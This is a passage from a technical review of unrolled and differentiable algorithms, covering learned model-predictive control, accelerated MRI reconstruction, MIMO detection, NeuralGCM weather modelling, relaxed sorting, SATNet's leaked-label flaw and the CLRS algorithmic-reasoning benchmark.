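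Zhang and colleagues have since removed most of the extra training time. Their solver handles many problems at once on a graphics processor, and their training method solves each problem once instead of repeatedly. On a simulated racing task, training an MPC layer took 7 minutes, compared with 5.35 hours with the standard method that Romero and colleagues used. Plain networks took 3 to 6 minutes but followed the track less accurately.

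They then tested the controller on a full-size Lexus LC 500 on a closed oval course with a puddle at a corner. In training, the simulator had varied the road's grip and placed puddles at random. The car completed all four trials with the learned cost weights, driving through the puddle 12 times, but spun out in all four trials with hand-tuned weights. Sideslip, the angle between where a car points and where it travels, never exceeded 4.2 degrees with the learned weights and reached 169 degrees with the hand-tuned ones. The researchers did not test a plain network in the car, so the trials don't separate the effect of the MPC layer from that of training with puddles.

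*End-to-end QP-based policies* (2026) describes simulation and hardware experiments in which training adjusts the optimisation problem itself. Its applications include tuning estimation and control together under strong disturbances. In *Stable Transformer-Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control* (2026), a small transformer reads the 11 most recent states and sets the parameters of the MPC layer. Training uses 2,048 simulated drones in parallel.

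All these uses on real machines are research trials. The machines also ran shorter chains of algorithms than the four-module system of 2019, which Karkus and colleagues tested only in simulation. The Lexus took its position from a GPS system, and the drone's network received no camera images.

### When the names stop fitting

Joint training does not ensure that the "motion model" and "collision penalty" in these systems accurately describe motion and collisions. Suppose the cart's motion model also has a learned number b, so that it predicts that a control u moves the cart by b·u. The true value of b is 1. With b = 1 and θ = 3, the controller always chooses u = −0.75x. With b = 0.5 and θ = 2.4, it chooses the same control in every state. Data on the expert's actions therefore cannot distinguish the two models, although the second predicts only half the true effect of every control.

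In QMDP-Net, the filter and the planner both need a model of how the robot moves. Karkus, Hsu and Lee found that sharing one model could make the robot perform worse, so they let each module learn its own. Each model is then suited to the algorithm that uses it.

Such models cause problems when someone replaces a part. In task D, a controller trained with the separately trained filter and planner succeeded in 76.6% of trials when used with them. With the jointly trained filter and planner, which were much better, it succeeded in only 70.2%, because it had adapted to the behavior of the old modules. Inflated numbers can also mislead a person who inspects them. For example, a filter that assumes most moves fail would be a poor guide to whether the wheels are slipping.

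One remedy is to keep training from changing the parts that must stay true. In the drone and the Lexus, training changed only the cost function, not the equations of motion. The predicted path still follows those equations, although the learned cost function is hard to interpret. In the Lexus, training made the weights on turning rate and sideslip about 100 times larger than an engineer had set them. A person can still interpret this change, since it keeps the car far from a slide.

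Another remedy is to add losses that train each quantity to represent what it is named for. In *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners*, Ishida and Henriques (2021) trained a value iteration network on 4,000 mazes and found that, in 24.6% of positions, it scored some move into a wall at least as high as some legal move. Their own planner separately predicts which moves are possible in each place. Extra losses push its motion model towards the moves recorded in the demonstrations and its predictions of possible moves towards the expert's choices. With this planner, the rate fell to 1.6%. The planner also learned to find objects in indoor photographs taken by a real robot.

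Such losses limit what joint training can repair. A motion model that has to match recorded moves can't learn to jump two cells, so joint training couldn't make up for the puddle robot's short-sighted planner. Zhang and colleagues face the same choice in their next step, learning the car's cost function and dynamics together. They call it an open question how much physical accuracy to give up for better driving.

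## Image reconstruction, signal processing and weather

Physicists know very precisely how a medical scanner turns a body into measurements, but they cannot write down what the inside of a body usually looks like. A fast scan collects too little data to reconstruct an image without that knowledge. Networks for image reconstruction therefore keep the physics of the scanner and the steps of an iterative solver fixed, and learn only what a plausible image looks like. Wireless receivers and some weather models similarly fix the known parts and learn the rest.

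### Sparse coding in a few steps

The pattern goes back to sparse coding, the problem for which Gregor and LeCun built their unrolled network in 2010. Given a signal x and a matrix W whose columns are building blocks, the task is to find weights z, most of them zero, that rebuild the signal:

minimise ½‖x − Wz‖² + α Σ|zᵢ|

The first term measures the misfit, and the second penalises large weights and pushes most of them to exactly zero. The standard method, the iterative shrinkage and thresholding algorithm (ISTA), takes a gradient step on the misfit and then shrinks every weight. Shrinking moves a weight towards zero by a fixed amount θ and sets it to zero if it is smaller than θ. With h for the shrinking, one iteration is

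z ← h(Wₑx + Sz), with Wₑ = Wᵀ/L, S = I − WᵀW/L and θ = α/L

A larger L means a smaller step, and L has to exceed the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW. The matrix S makes a large weight on one building block lower the weights on similar ones, such as another block that would fit the same edge in a picture.

With a single building block W = 1, a signal x = 3 and α = 1, the best weight is 2. With L = 2, the iterations give 1, 1.5 and 1.75, but a single layer with Wₑ = 1 and θ = 1 gives 2 from any starting guess. An engineer could have picked this better step by hand, but with hundreds of overlapping blocks, the step has to be short enough for the worst possible combination, even if that combination never occurs in real signals.

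Gregor and LeCun's network, learned ISTA or LISTA, keeps the form of the iteration and learns Wₑ, S and θ. They trained it on patches of 10 by 10 pixels from photographs, with the exact weights as the target. The errors below are squared distances from those weights, and FISTA is a faster version of ISTA that adds momentum:

| Building blocks | FISTA, 1 iteration | One learned layer without S | LISTA, 1 iteration | LISTA, 3 iterations | LISTA, 7 iterations |
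|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21 | 3.29 | 1.50 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| 400 | 22 | 4.82 | 2.45 | 2.12 | 1.62 |

Gregor and LeCun report an overall speed-up of about 20 times for approximate answers. They attribute it to the network having to work only for signals like those in its training set, whereas ISTA has to work for all signals. According to *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds* (2018), networks of 10 to 20 layers typically match ISTA with 10 to 100 times fewer iterations on new signals from the same source as the training signals.

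In handwritten digit recognition, a classifier that used the weights after ten steps of a learned solver got 2.32% of digits wrong, compared with 5.24% for ten steps of the same solver without learning. Running the ordinary solver to convergence lowered the error to 2.15% but took about four times as long.

Unlike the original algorithm, the learned version is not guaranteed to approach the right answer if it runs for more steps than it had in training. With many steps and random starting matrices, one of Gregor and LeCun's learned solvers did worse than the algorithm it was based on. Starting from the algorithm's own matrices largely fixed this, much as it did for the solver layer that removes noise from signals.

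### Recovering an image from too few measurements

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) does not record an image directly. The scanner measures spatial frequencies, meaning how strongly the image varies at each scale and in each direction, and it collects them line by line at a fixed rate. Skipping three lines out of four makes the scan four times as fast, but converting the remaining lines into a picture in the usual way produces overlapping ghost images. The measurements are

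y = Ax + noise

where x is the image. The matrix A weights the image by the sensitivity of each receiver coil, converts it to frequencies and drops the lines that the scanner skipped.

An image of two pixels has just two spatial frequencies, the sum of the pixels and their difference. Suppose the true image is (7, 3) and the scanner measures only the sum, so that y = 10. The images (5, 5), (7, 3) and (2, 8) all fit this measurement equally well. An unrolled network starts with a rough image and applies the same kind of layer again and again:

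x ← x − ηAᵀ(Ax − y) + C(x)

The middle term, often called the data-consistency step, is a gradient step that reduces the misfit between the image and the measurements. C is a convolutional network that adds a learned correction. Starting from (0, 0) with η = ½, the gradient step gives (5, 5). Suppose C has learned from other images that the left pixel is usually brighter, and adds (2.5, −1.5). This gives (7.5, 3.5), whose sum is 11. In the second layer, the gradient step removes the excess and gives (7, 3), and C adds no further correction.

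The gradient step corrected the sum because the scanner had measured it. The difference of 4 came entirely from the learned correction. If the true image had been (4, 6), the measurement and the network's output would have been the same.

Older methods use a hand-written assumption in place of C, for example that images consist of smooth areas with few edges. This often makes the result look blocky, because tissue is more complicated than that.

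### Small networks and few patients

Hammernik, Klatzer and colleagues (2017), in *Learning a Variational Network for Reconstruction of Accelerated MRI Data*, built the first learned method for the multi-coil data that hospital scanners produce. Their network had ten layers of this kind and 131,050 parameters. In each layer, C was a single set of 48 filters, each with a learned response curve. They trained a separate network for each type of knee scan, using 200 image slices from ten patients, and tested it on ten other patients.

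The main measure was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns in two images and equals 1 for identical images. For one common type of scan at fourfold acceleration, a conventional linear method scored 0.817, a method with a hand-written assumption 0.872 and the variational network 0.904. The network took 0.19 seconds per slice, and the method with the hand-written assumption took 11.7 seconds. The test patients' torn ligaments, damaged cartilage and bone transplant remained visible, although none of these appeared in the training data.

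*MoDL* stays closer to a real solver. Aggarwal, Mani and Jacob (2017), in *MoDL*, use the same convolutional network in every layer, and they replace the single gradient step by a complete solution of

minimise ‖Ax − y‖² + λ‖x − z‖²

where z is the image after the network has cleaned it up. With a single receiver coil, this has a simple solution. Every measured frequency becomes (measured value + λ · value in z)/(1 + λ), and every other frequency keeps its value from z. If the scanner measured 10, the network proposes 11 and λ is 0.1, the result is 10.09. With several coils, an iterative solver has to find the answer. Its gradient comes from implicit differentiation, so extra solver steps take almost no extra memory.

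Using one network for all ten layers reduced the parameters from 1.14 million to 113,929. Aggarwal and colleagues trained it on 360 slices from four volunteers and tested it on a fifth. They had too few real scans to measure how much data the method needs, so they used simulated scans of cat and dog photographs. Increasing the training set from 100 images to 2,100 improved the shared network by only about one decibel. A version with separate weights in each layer and three times as many parameters needed far more images to reach the same quality.

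The fixed physics also let the network reconstruct scans at 12-fold and 14-fold acceleration after training at tenfold, because a new sampling pattern changes only A, which the network receives as an input. A plain image-to-image network, which turns the ghosted picture into a clean one, has to learn to undo a particular sampling pattern. It also has to be large, because skipped lines spread each pixel's signal across the whole picture.

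### How much the algorithm contributes

Later networks grew much larger. Sriram, Zbontar and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-End Variational Networks for Accelerated MRI Reconstruction*, replaced the small filters with a U-Net, a convolutional network that processes an image at several resolutions and is itself a standard plain network for reconstruction. They then added two refinements and measured the effect of each on knee scans at fourfold acceleration:

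| Network | Parameters | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Original variational network | about 150,000 | 0.818 |
| With U-Nets as the learned part | 29.5 million | 0.919 |
| Also keeping the intermediate results as frequencies | 29.5 million | 0.922 |
| Also learning the coil sensitivities | 30 million | 0.923 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the larger learned part. Learning the coil sensitivities, which are part of A, helped more when the scanner collected few of the central lines that engineers normally use to estimate them. At eightfold acceleration with random sampling, learning them raised the SSIM from 0.871 to 0.878.

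The algorithm still improved results on brain scans, where the unrolled network scored 0.959 at fourfold acceleration and 0.943 at eightfold, against 0.945 and 0.915 for a U-Net alone. The unrolled network did almost as well with an eighth of the data as the U-Net did with a quarter.

The choice of unrolled algorithm seems to make little difference. *Recurrent Variational Network* (2021) compares four networks built on different iterative schemes. At fourfold acceleration they scored between 0.957 and 0.960, compared with 0.943 for a U-Net. At eightfold acceleration they scored between 0.938 and 0.941, compared with 0.922. All four repeatedly compare the reconstruction with the measurements. Both studies test only one plain network, the U-Net, so they do not show how a stronger one would perform.

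### The fastMRI challenges

Until 2018, most groups worked on small private collections of scans, which made their results hard to compare. New York University and Facebook then released fastMRI, a large public set of raw scanner data, and held two competitions. *Advancing machine learning for MR image reconstruction with an open competition* (Knoll, Murrell and colleagues, 2020) describes the first, held in 2019, which used 1,594 knee examinations. Entrants reconstructed images from a quarter or an eighth of the data, and a panel of seven radiologists ranked the four best entries in each track.

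All 33 entries were neural networks. The winners of all three tracks combined a learned part with a term that compares the image with the measurements. At fourfold acceleration, the best four were so close that an entry tied for the lowest average rank was the favourite of three of the seven radiologists. All four failed to show a small bony growth. At eightfold acceleration, none of the four finalists showed a tear in the meniscus, the cartilage pad in the knee. Knoll and colleagues note that any other method might also have lost such details at these accelerations.

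The organisers of the 2020 challenge used brain scans and supplied the network of Sriram and colleagues as the baseline in place of a U-Net (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020, *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction*). All the finalists again used an iterative design that returns to the measurements. The winner, the company AIRS Medical, had the largest network, with 200 million parameters, and scored 0.964 at fourfold acceleration. The next two scored 0.960 and 0.959, although one had 21 million parameters and the other 155 million. Another finalist had only 841,000.

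In 16 of 18 cases, the finalist with the highest SSIM score also got the radiologists' best rating. At eightfold acceleration, several radiologists said that none of the images would be acceptable in practice.

The designs that specialists chose for the challenges are good evidence that unrolling works. However, the challenges were not controlled comparisons, because the entries differed in size, training time and many other ways.

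### Invented and missing detail

Some of the best-scoring reconstruction networks of 2020 added false features to their images. One added a blood vessel near surgical staples, another added a fold to the brain's surface, and a third produced a bright line that looked like a fluid-filled cleft. In other images, a network made an abnormality resemble normal anatomy, which is more dangerous because it is less likely to prompt a closer look. These images still had high SSIM scores because SSIM is averaged over the whole image, so a few wrong pixels hardly change it.

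The two-pixel example shows why the algorithm does not prevent this. The data-consistency step can correct an image only where it contradicts the measurements, so it cannot remove an invented vessel that consists mostly of unmeasured frequencies. With more acceleration, the scanner measures fewer frequencies and the learned part has to supply more of the image.

Researchers have not found a reliable automatic check for hallucinations. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) searched the fastMRI dataset for different images with nearly the same measurements, because such pairs would reveal which details a network can confuse. Even the closest pairs differed too much for this to work. The review *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024) concludes that the best safeguard for now is to have radiologists examine the images, in the hope that they notice hallucinations.

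Another concern is that tiny disturbances in the measurements could cause large errors. *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (2019) found such disturbances for several networks and concluded that deep learning typically gives unstable methods. The same disturbances hardly affected a classical method, but the researchers had searched for ones that harm the networks, so the comparison was uneven.

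Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, repeated the search for harmful disturbances separately for each method, including the classical one. Every method was vulnerable to disturbances designed for it, and those designed for the classical method had little effect on a U-Net. The test covered ten images and the search may have missed the worst case, so the results cannot be used to rank the methods. The classical method was also worse than the networks at preserving small abnormalities in real scans.

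### A different scanner

A network usually has to work on scanners that did not supply its training data. The 2020 challenge tested this with networks trained only on Siemens data and applied to scans from Philips and GE machines. Scanners normally record more points along each line than the image needs, but the GE machine discarded the surplus before saving the data. According to Muckley and colleagues, this difference alone can lower a network's SSIM by 0.1 to 0.4 if nobody adjusts for it, which is far more than the gap between a U-Net and the best unrolled network. The fixed part of an unrolled network works well only if its description of the data is accurate, and the GE data did not match that description.

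Even when the physics is right, an unrolled network is no more robust than other methods to images that look different from its training data. Darestani and colleagues tuned several methods on fastMRI knee scans and tested them on knee scans from Stanford. The U-Net, the variational network, the classical method and networks that need no training data all lost similar amounts of quality. The classical method was affected because its settings also have to be tuned on a particular set of scans. The variational network remained the best because it had started ahead.

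In *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI*, Lin and Heckel (2023) found that more varied training data helped much more than a change of architecture. They trained a U-Net, an image transformer and a variational network on different combinations of body parts, scan types and magnet strengths. With every architecture, training on several kinds of scan together improved results on kinds absent from the training set, without worsening results on any single kind. Networks trained on a varied set of healthy people also reconstructed abnormalities as accurately as networks that had seen abnormalities in training.

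Lin and Heckel also found that, with long training, quality kept rising slightly on scans like the training data but fell sharply on unfamiliar ones, so it is better to stop early.

### From the challenge to the clinic

Scanner manufacturers were involved early in research on unrolled networks. A team from Philips and Leiden University Medical Center won the eightfold track in 2019 and shared first place in the fourfold track, and Siemens staff competed in 2020.

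The best clinical evidence that Muckley and colleagues cite is an earlier study of knee scans accelerated fourfold. It found images from the end-to-end variational network interchangeable with full scans, meaning roughly that radiologists could use either without changing their diagnoses. Many hospitals were using only twofold acceleration at the time. The challenge results are further from clinical use because the organisers deleted lines from complete scans. A scanner that really skips lines produces slightly different signals, so they recommend testing the methods on truly accelerated scans before using them on patients.

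### Diffusion and foundation models

Diffusion models have since become competitive with unrolled networks. *Variational Network with Wavelet-based UNET in Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* (2026) compares an unrolled network with several of them on single-coil knee scans at fourfold acceleration. On fat-suppressed scans, the unrolled network scored 0.663 and the three diffusion models scored between 0.503 and 0.608. On scans without fat suppression, the unrolled network had a higher SSIM than the best diffusion model (0.85 against 0.812), but the diffusion model had lower pixel error.

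These figures give only a rough ranking. For the same kind of scan at the same acceleration, the paper lists an SSIM of 0.458 for a U-Net in one table and 0.578 for a U-Net in another. This gap is twice the unrolled network's lead over the best diffusion model on those scans.

Foundation models, large networks pretrained on broad collections of data, have so far been used in this field as components of unrolled networks. *Are Natural-Domain Foundation Models Effective for Accelerated Cardiac MRI Reconstruction?* (2026) uses one trained on everyday photographs to guide the learned correction, and keeps the comparison with the measurements in every layer. In November 2026, Lamb and Doneva's *FM-Recon* fed features from frozen foundation models, whose weights do not change during training, into an unrolled network for heart scans. Image quality improved, mainly at moderate acceleration. At high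 acceleration the ghosting in the input is worse, which may make the features less useful, even though pretraining might be expected to help most when there are few measurements.

Other recent work tries to improve the unrolled networks themselves. Hammernik and colleagues found that the image does not improve steadily from layer to layer, because the training loss measures only the last layer's output. *FLAT* (2025) found the same fluctuations in a modern network with 12 stages and proposes a training method that makes each stage improve on the one before. *Scalable Unrolled Chains for MRI Reconstruction* (2026) aims to reduce training memory. It uses one network for all stages, as *MoDL* did, but also conditions that network on the current stage.

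### Wireless receivers

A base station with many antennas solves a similar problem thousands of times a second. Several devices transmit at once, each antenna receives a mixture, and the receiver has to recover the symbols x from y = Hx + noise, where H describes how the signals travel. Engineers call this MIMO (multiple input, multiple output) detection. Each symbol comes from a small fixed set, so the most accurate method is to try every combination, but 16 symbols with four possible values each already give 4.3 billion combinations. Unrolled detectors instead run a fixed number of steps that reduce the misfit ‖y − Hx‖², with a learned part that moves each estimate towards a permitted symbol. Signal-processing researchers usually call this deep unfolding, and *Comprehensive Review of Deep Unfolding Techniques for Next-Generation Wireless Communication Systems* (2025) cites 14 works just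 on detection with very large antenna arrays.

A fixed number of steps suits hardware because the delay is known in advance. *In-Memory Computing Enabled Deep MIMO Detection to Support Ultra-Low-Latency Communications* (2025) maps DetNet, an unfolded detector, onto chips that do arithmetic inside their memory. In simulations, its accuracy was close to that of the exhaustive method. It processed up to 159 times as much data per second as other specialised detector chips and was 8.1 times as energy-efficient, though much of this gain must come from the chip rather than the unfolding. Adding steps made the detector more accurate but increased the delay in proportion. *Deep Unfolding for MIMO Signal Detection* (Ge and Koshizuka, 2025) presents a detector that, in simulations, detected signals better than earlier methods with fewer iterations. It has only a few trainable parameters and calculates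 directly with complex numbers, which describe radio signals naturally.

### Weather and climate

A conventional weather model also has a part that physicists know well and a part that they have to approximate. The first solves the equations of air flow, heat and moisture on a global grid. The second covers everything smaller than a grid cell, such as a thundercloud when cells are 100 kilometres wide. The solver cannot represent anything that small, so modellers add hand-tuned formulas, called parameterisations, for the average effect of clouds, turbulence and radiation.

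*Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023) presents NeuralGCM, which keeps a solver for the large-scale flow and replaces the hand-tuned formulas for the rest with a learned part. The solver is differentiable, so training can send the forecast error back through it to the learned part. The learned part can therefore also compensate for the solver's errors on a coarse grid.

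The atmosphere is chaotic, so a gradient through a very long forecast would explode like the one through the simulated four-legged robot. Training therefore has to use forecasts much shorter than the decades a climate simulation covers, and the solver and network together have to keep the simulation stable over those decades.

Fully learned forecasters have no solver. They predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead from its present state, and repeat this step to forecast further ahead. This avoids the work of solving the equations, but the network has to learn from data how air moves, and nothing in its design holds it to the equations as errors build up over many steps. NeuralGCM keeps that constraint for the large-scale flow. But its learned part models clouds and radiation based only on the weather it was trained on, so it could also be wrong in a much warmer climate.

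## Discrete algorithms and logical reasoning

A sorting program puts a list of any length in order, but a neural network that has learned to sort short lists may fail on longer ones. Researchers have tried to give networks the program's reliability in three ways, which differ in what has to be learned. A relaxed sorter keeps the steps of a known algorithm, so training changes only the network that feeds it. SATNet, a layer for logic puzzles, has a fixed solver but learns the rules that the solver tries to satisfy. In neural algorithmic reasoning, a network learns the steps of an algorithm by imitating them as the algorithm runs.

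### Learning from order alone

Petersen and colleagues trained a convolutional network with a relaxed version of bubble sort, using groups of five pictures of handwritten four-digit numbers. The only label was the correct order of each group. Bubble sort goes through a list and swaps neighbours that are out of order. The network gives each picture a score, and the scores enter the sorter in the correct order of the pictures, so if the scores are right, the sorter has nothing to swap.

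The relaxation turns each comparison into a probability p that a swap is needed. The loss is the probability of at least one swap:

L = 1 − Π(1 − p)

Suppose a group has only two pictures, and the network gives the picture of the smaller number a score of 0.5 and the other a score of 0.2. With the sharpness β = 8 that the researchers used, p is 1/(1 + exp(−8 · 0.3)), or about 0.92. A gradient step then lowers the first score and raises the second. To get the order right in thousands of groups, the network has to learn to tell the digits apart, although the labels don't include the digits.

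The table shows how often the scores put a whole group of new pictures in the correct order. NeuralSort and optimal transport are earlier relaxations designed specifically for sorting.

| Pictures per group | NeuralSort | Optimal transport | Relaxed bubble sort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92.0% | 92.8% | 94.4% |
| 5 | 79.0% | 81.1% | 84.2% |
| 7 | 63.6% | 65.6% | 70.7% |

Bubble sort suits this task because it makes no swaps in a sorted list. Quicksort, which is usually much faster, may swap items even in a sorted list, so the same loss would penalise correct scores. After training, an ordinary sorting routine orders the scores.

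Petersen also relaxed sorting networks, which sort a list by a fixed sequence of steps that each put two numbers in order. A relaxed step replaces the smaller of a and b with a mixture:

a · σ(b − a) + b · σ(a − b)

For 3 and 4 with β = 1, the mixture gives 3.27 instead of 3. It can also fall when one of its inputs rises, which a true minimum never does. If b is 0, the mixture rises with a until a reaches about 1.28, then falls back towards 0. Beyond that point, gradient descent would move a the wrong way. The thesis works out which relaxed sorting networks avoid this error, and reports substantially better results on learning from rankings.

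Labels can be even less direct than an order. Petersen and colleagues trained a letter classifier on pairs of handwritten strings, 32 letters each, where the only label was the smallest number of edits that turns one string into the other. Their relaxation of the standard algorithm for this edit distance involves more than 1,000 relaxed statements. When the strings contained only two different letters, the classifier got 96% of letters right for O and X but only 57% for I and L, where guessing gives 50%. With strings of O, S, X and L, it got 48.7% right, compared with 44.8% when trained with a simpler distance.

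The edit distance between two strings stays the same if every O becomes an X and every X an O in both. The classifier can therefore learn to tell the two letters apart, but not which one is called O, so the researchers had to match its classes to the letters afterwards. SATNet has the same problem, but it is much harder to see there.

### Relaxed logic gates

Logical operations have simple relaxations. If a and b are the probabilities that two independent statements are true, "a and b" becomes ab and "a or b" becomes a + b − ab. Petersen built networks out of logic gates relaxed in this way. Each gate starts as a mixture of the possible operations on two inputs, and training shifts the weight towards one of them. The finished network keeps only the most likely operation for each gate and runs on plain bits, which makes it very fast. Because training chooses the circuit, the relaxation makes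 the network fast but doesn't build a known algorithm into it.

### A layer that learns the rules of Sudoku

A program can solve every valid Sudoku puzzle if it is given the rules. *SATNet* (Wang, Donti and colleagues, 2019) introduced a layer that learns the rules from solved puzzles. The layer is based on maximum satisfiability (MAXSAT), the problem of finding values for true-or-false variables that satisfy as many clauses in a list as possible. Sudoku takes 729 variables, one for each digit in each of the 81 cells. A typical clause is that two cells in the same row are not both 5.

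To make the problem differentiable, the layer replaces each variable with a vector of length 1. A fixed vector t stands for "true", and −t stands for "false". If a variable's vector lies in between, the variable is true with a probability that depends on the vector's angle to t. At 60 degrees, the probability is two-thirds.

For the clause "not both A and B", the layer minimizes the length of t + a + b. If A is true, then a = t, and the sum is shortest when b = −t, which makes B false. If A is false, a cancels t, so the sum has length 1 whatever b is, and the clause does not restrict B. With many clauses, the solver adjusts one vector at a time until the vectors stop changing.

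In the Sudoku layer, the coefficients of up to 600 clauses are the learned weights. Their gradient comes from implicit differentiation.

Wang and colleagues trained on 9,000 puzzles and tested on 1,000 others. Their baseline was a convolutional network that also received a list of the cells to fill in. The table shows the share of completely correct boards:

| Version | Convolutional network, training puzzles | Convolutional network, new puzzles | SATNet, training puzzles | SATNet, new puzzles |
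|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.4% | 15.1% | 99.8% | 98.3% |
| Shuffled | 0.01% | 0% | 99.7% | 98.3% |
| Pictures of digits | 89% | 0.1% | 93.6% | 63.2% |

In the shuffled version, Wang and colleagues rearranged the variables in the same way for every puzzle. This destroys the visible layout of rows and squares but leaves the logic unchanged, and SATNet did just as well. In the picture version, a small convolutional network first reads the handwritten digits. It reads 99.2% of them correctly, and puzzles show 36.2 digits on average, so they put the best possible score at 0.992 to the power of 36.2, or 74.7%.

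In another test, a chain of SATNet layers learned to tell whether a string of 40 bits has an odd number of ones. The only label was the final answer for each string. An LSTM did little better than guessing.

### The leaked labels

The picture version attracted the most attention because it seemed to show that a network could learn a puzzle's rules and how to read its digits at the same time, from solved boards alone. *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Chang, Flokas and colleagues, 2023; first appeared in 2020) found a flaw in the training code.

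The loss compared all 81 cells with the solution, including those given in the puzzle. This is harmless in the ordinary version, because the layer copies the given cells unchanged and they produce no error. In the picture version, the digit reader supplies the values of those cells, so the loss trained it on the correct digit for each picture, though it was supposed to learn without these labels.

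Chang and colleagues removed the given cells from the loss and repeated the experiments ten times with different random starting weights. Accuracy on ordinary Sudoku stayed at 97.6%, but accuracy on puzzles given as pictures was 0% in every run. Even with the given cells left in the loss, training on pictures failed in eight of the ten runs, and average accuracy on new puzzles was only 11.9%. In the two successful runs, the Sudoku layer started to improve only after the digit reader had learned.

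The missing ability is symbol grounding, which means learning which symbol each picture stands for without being told. Chang and colleagues therefore devised a much simpler test, in which the network reads one digit and the SATNet layer only has to match ten inputs to ten outputs. With some settings, the system did no better than chance, even though gradients reached every part of it. It reached 99% accuracy after tuning, which included giving the digit reader a lower learning rate than the SATNet layer.

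Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, fixed the picture version by splitting the problem. A separate network first groups the digit pictures by appearance, getting about 95% of them right without any labels. Training then matches each group to a digit while SATNet learns the rules. This raised accuracy from 0% to 64.8%, about what SATNet had seemed to reach with the leak.

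A network without a logic solver has since done better. The model in *Learning to Solve Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Recurrent Transformer* (2023) solved 93.5% of the boards in SATNet's picture dataset, well above the supposed limit of 74.7%. That limit was calculated on the assumption that misread digits can't be corrected, but a network that has learned the rules can correct them using the other cells.

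The learned rules are also difficult to inspect. In *Learning Reliable Logical Rules with SATNet* (2023), a SATNet layer solved 88.3% of ordinary 9×9 puzzles. When the researchers translated its weights back into logic, they got hundreds of thousands of clauses, whereas about 9,000 are enough when the rules are written by hand. For 4×4 puzzles, once they added the rule that a cell holds only one digit, they could prove that the learned rules were equivalent to the real ones.

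### Imitating an algorithm's steps

The systems in the earlier sections pass a small set of numbers to an exact algorithm, such as one cost per map tile for Dijkstra's algorithm. Veličković and Blundell (2021) call this the algorithmic bottleneck in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*. Real traffic is complicated, but a route planner receives only one number per road and treats it as exact. If the network has too little training data to predict these numbers well, the planner finds the best route for the predicted numbers, which may be a poor one in real traffic.

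They propose replacing the algorithm with a network that imitates it but works on long lists of numbers for each road. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train an encoder, a processor and a decoder together to reproduce the algorithm on artificial inputs, where the right answers are easy to compute. The processor learns to perform one step of the algorithm.
2. Replace the encoder and decoder with new networks that suit the real data, such as traffic reports.
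3. Keep the processor's weights fixed, and train only the new encoder and decoder on the real task.

The algorithm's steps are therefore fixed while the network learns the real task, as with an algorithmic prior, but they were themselves learned and may contain errors. The approach's performance depends on how faithfully the learned steps imitate the algorithm.

### The CLRS benchmark

*The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard test of this. It covers 30 algorithms, including four for sorting and others for shortest paths and string matching. They come from a well-known textbook, and the benchmark is named after its authors' initials.

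The benchmark represents every problem as a set of connected nodes. In sorting, each item in the list is a node that points to the item before it. Insertion sort, for example, turns the list 5, 2, 4, 3, 1 into 2, 5, 4, 3, 1, then 2, 4, 5, 3, 1, then 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 and finally 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. At each step, the benchmark records the pointers, the item being inserted and the place where it goes. These records of intermediate states are called hints.

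Training penalises errors in the hints as well as in the final answer. All sorting algorithms produce the same output, so only the hints show the network which one to imitate. At each training step, the network receives the correct hints half of the time and its own predictions otherwise. During testing, it has only its own predictions, but it still runs for as many steps as the real algorithm took.

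Most processors are graph neural networks. Each node sends a message to its neighbors, combines the messages it receives (usually by taking the maximum) and updates its own list of numbers.

The networks train on problems with 16 nodes and are tested on problems with 64. The processor that did best on new 16-node problems scored over 90% on nearly all the algorithms that Veličković and colleagues plotted. On 64-node problems, it averaged 45%, and 12% on sorting. A pointer graph network, which sends messages only along the connections given by the inputs and hints, had the best average on the 64-node problems, at 51%.

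Later networks do much better. Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction*, improved the encoder, which researchers had mostly neglected. They hide part of the algorithm's state during training, and the encoder has to fill it in from the rest. In depth-first search, for instance, a node that has a discovery time but no finishing time must be one the search is still exploring. These are the scores on the larger test problems:

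| Type of algorithm | Pointer graph network (2022) | Triplet-GMPNN (2022) | Huang and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs | 60.3% | 86.7% | 94.7% |
| Sorting | 15.5% | 86.5% | 90.5% |
| Search | 56.1% | 61.1% | 61.2% |
| String matching | 2.0% | 63.4% | 74.7% |

The average score across all 30 algorithms rose to 88.4%, from 83.6% for Triplet-GMPNN, a processor that also passes messages between groups of three nodes. The 88.4% is probably a little high, because Huang and colleagues report the best result among five settings for how much to hide. Their string-matching score also varied by almost 19 points between runs, and performance on search has hardly improved since 2022.

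Even the high scores are far from the reliability of a program. The score is the percentage of individual pointers predicted correctly, so 90.5% on a list of 64 items means about six wrong pointers on average, and a single wrong pointer is enough to make the order wrong.

Fitting the hints perfectly on small problems does not prevent such errors. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (2026) traces some failures on larger graphs to the numbers that a network carries from one step to the next, which let it learn solutions that work on small graphs but fail on large ones.

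One remedy is to allow each node only a limited set of distinct states and to handle continuous quantities, such as distances, separately. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) reports that a network Rodionov and Prokhorenkova built this way in 2025 achieved perfect scores on larger inputs for several graph algorithms. Like the value iteration network DT-VIN, it improved by becoming more like the algorithm.

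The tests are also getting larger. *FloydNet* (2026) extends them to 256 nodes and gives the model no correct hints at test time.

### Planning with an imitation of value iteration

In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoners are Implicit Planners*, Deac, Veličković and colleagues (2021) used the three-step procedure to build a planner, XLVIN. They first trained a graph neural network to perform value iteration on random artificial decision problems, then fixed its weights and placed it inside an agent that learns by trial and error.

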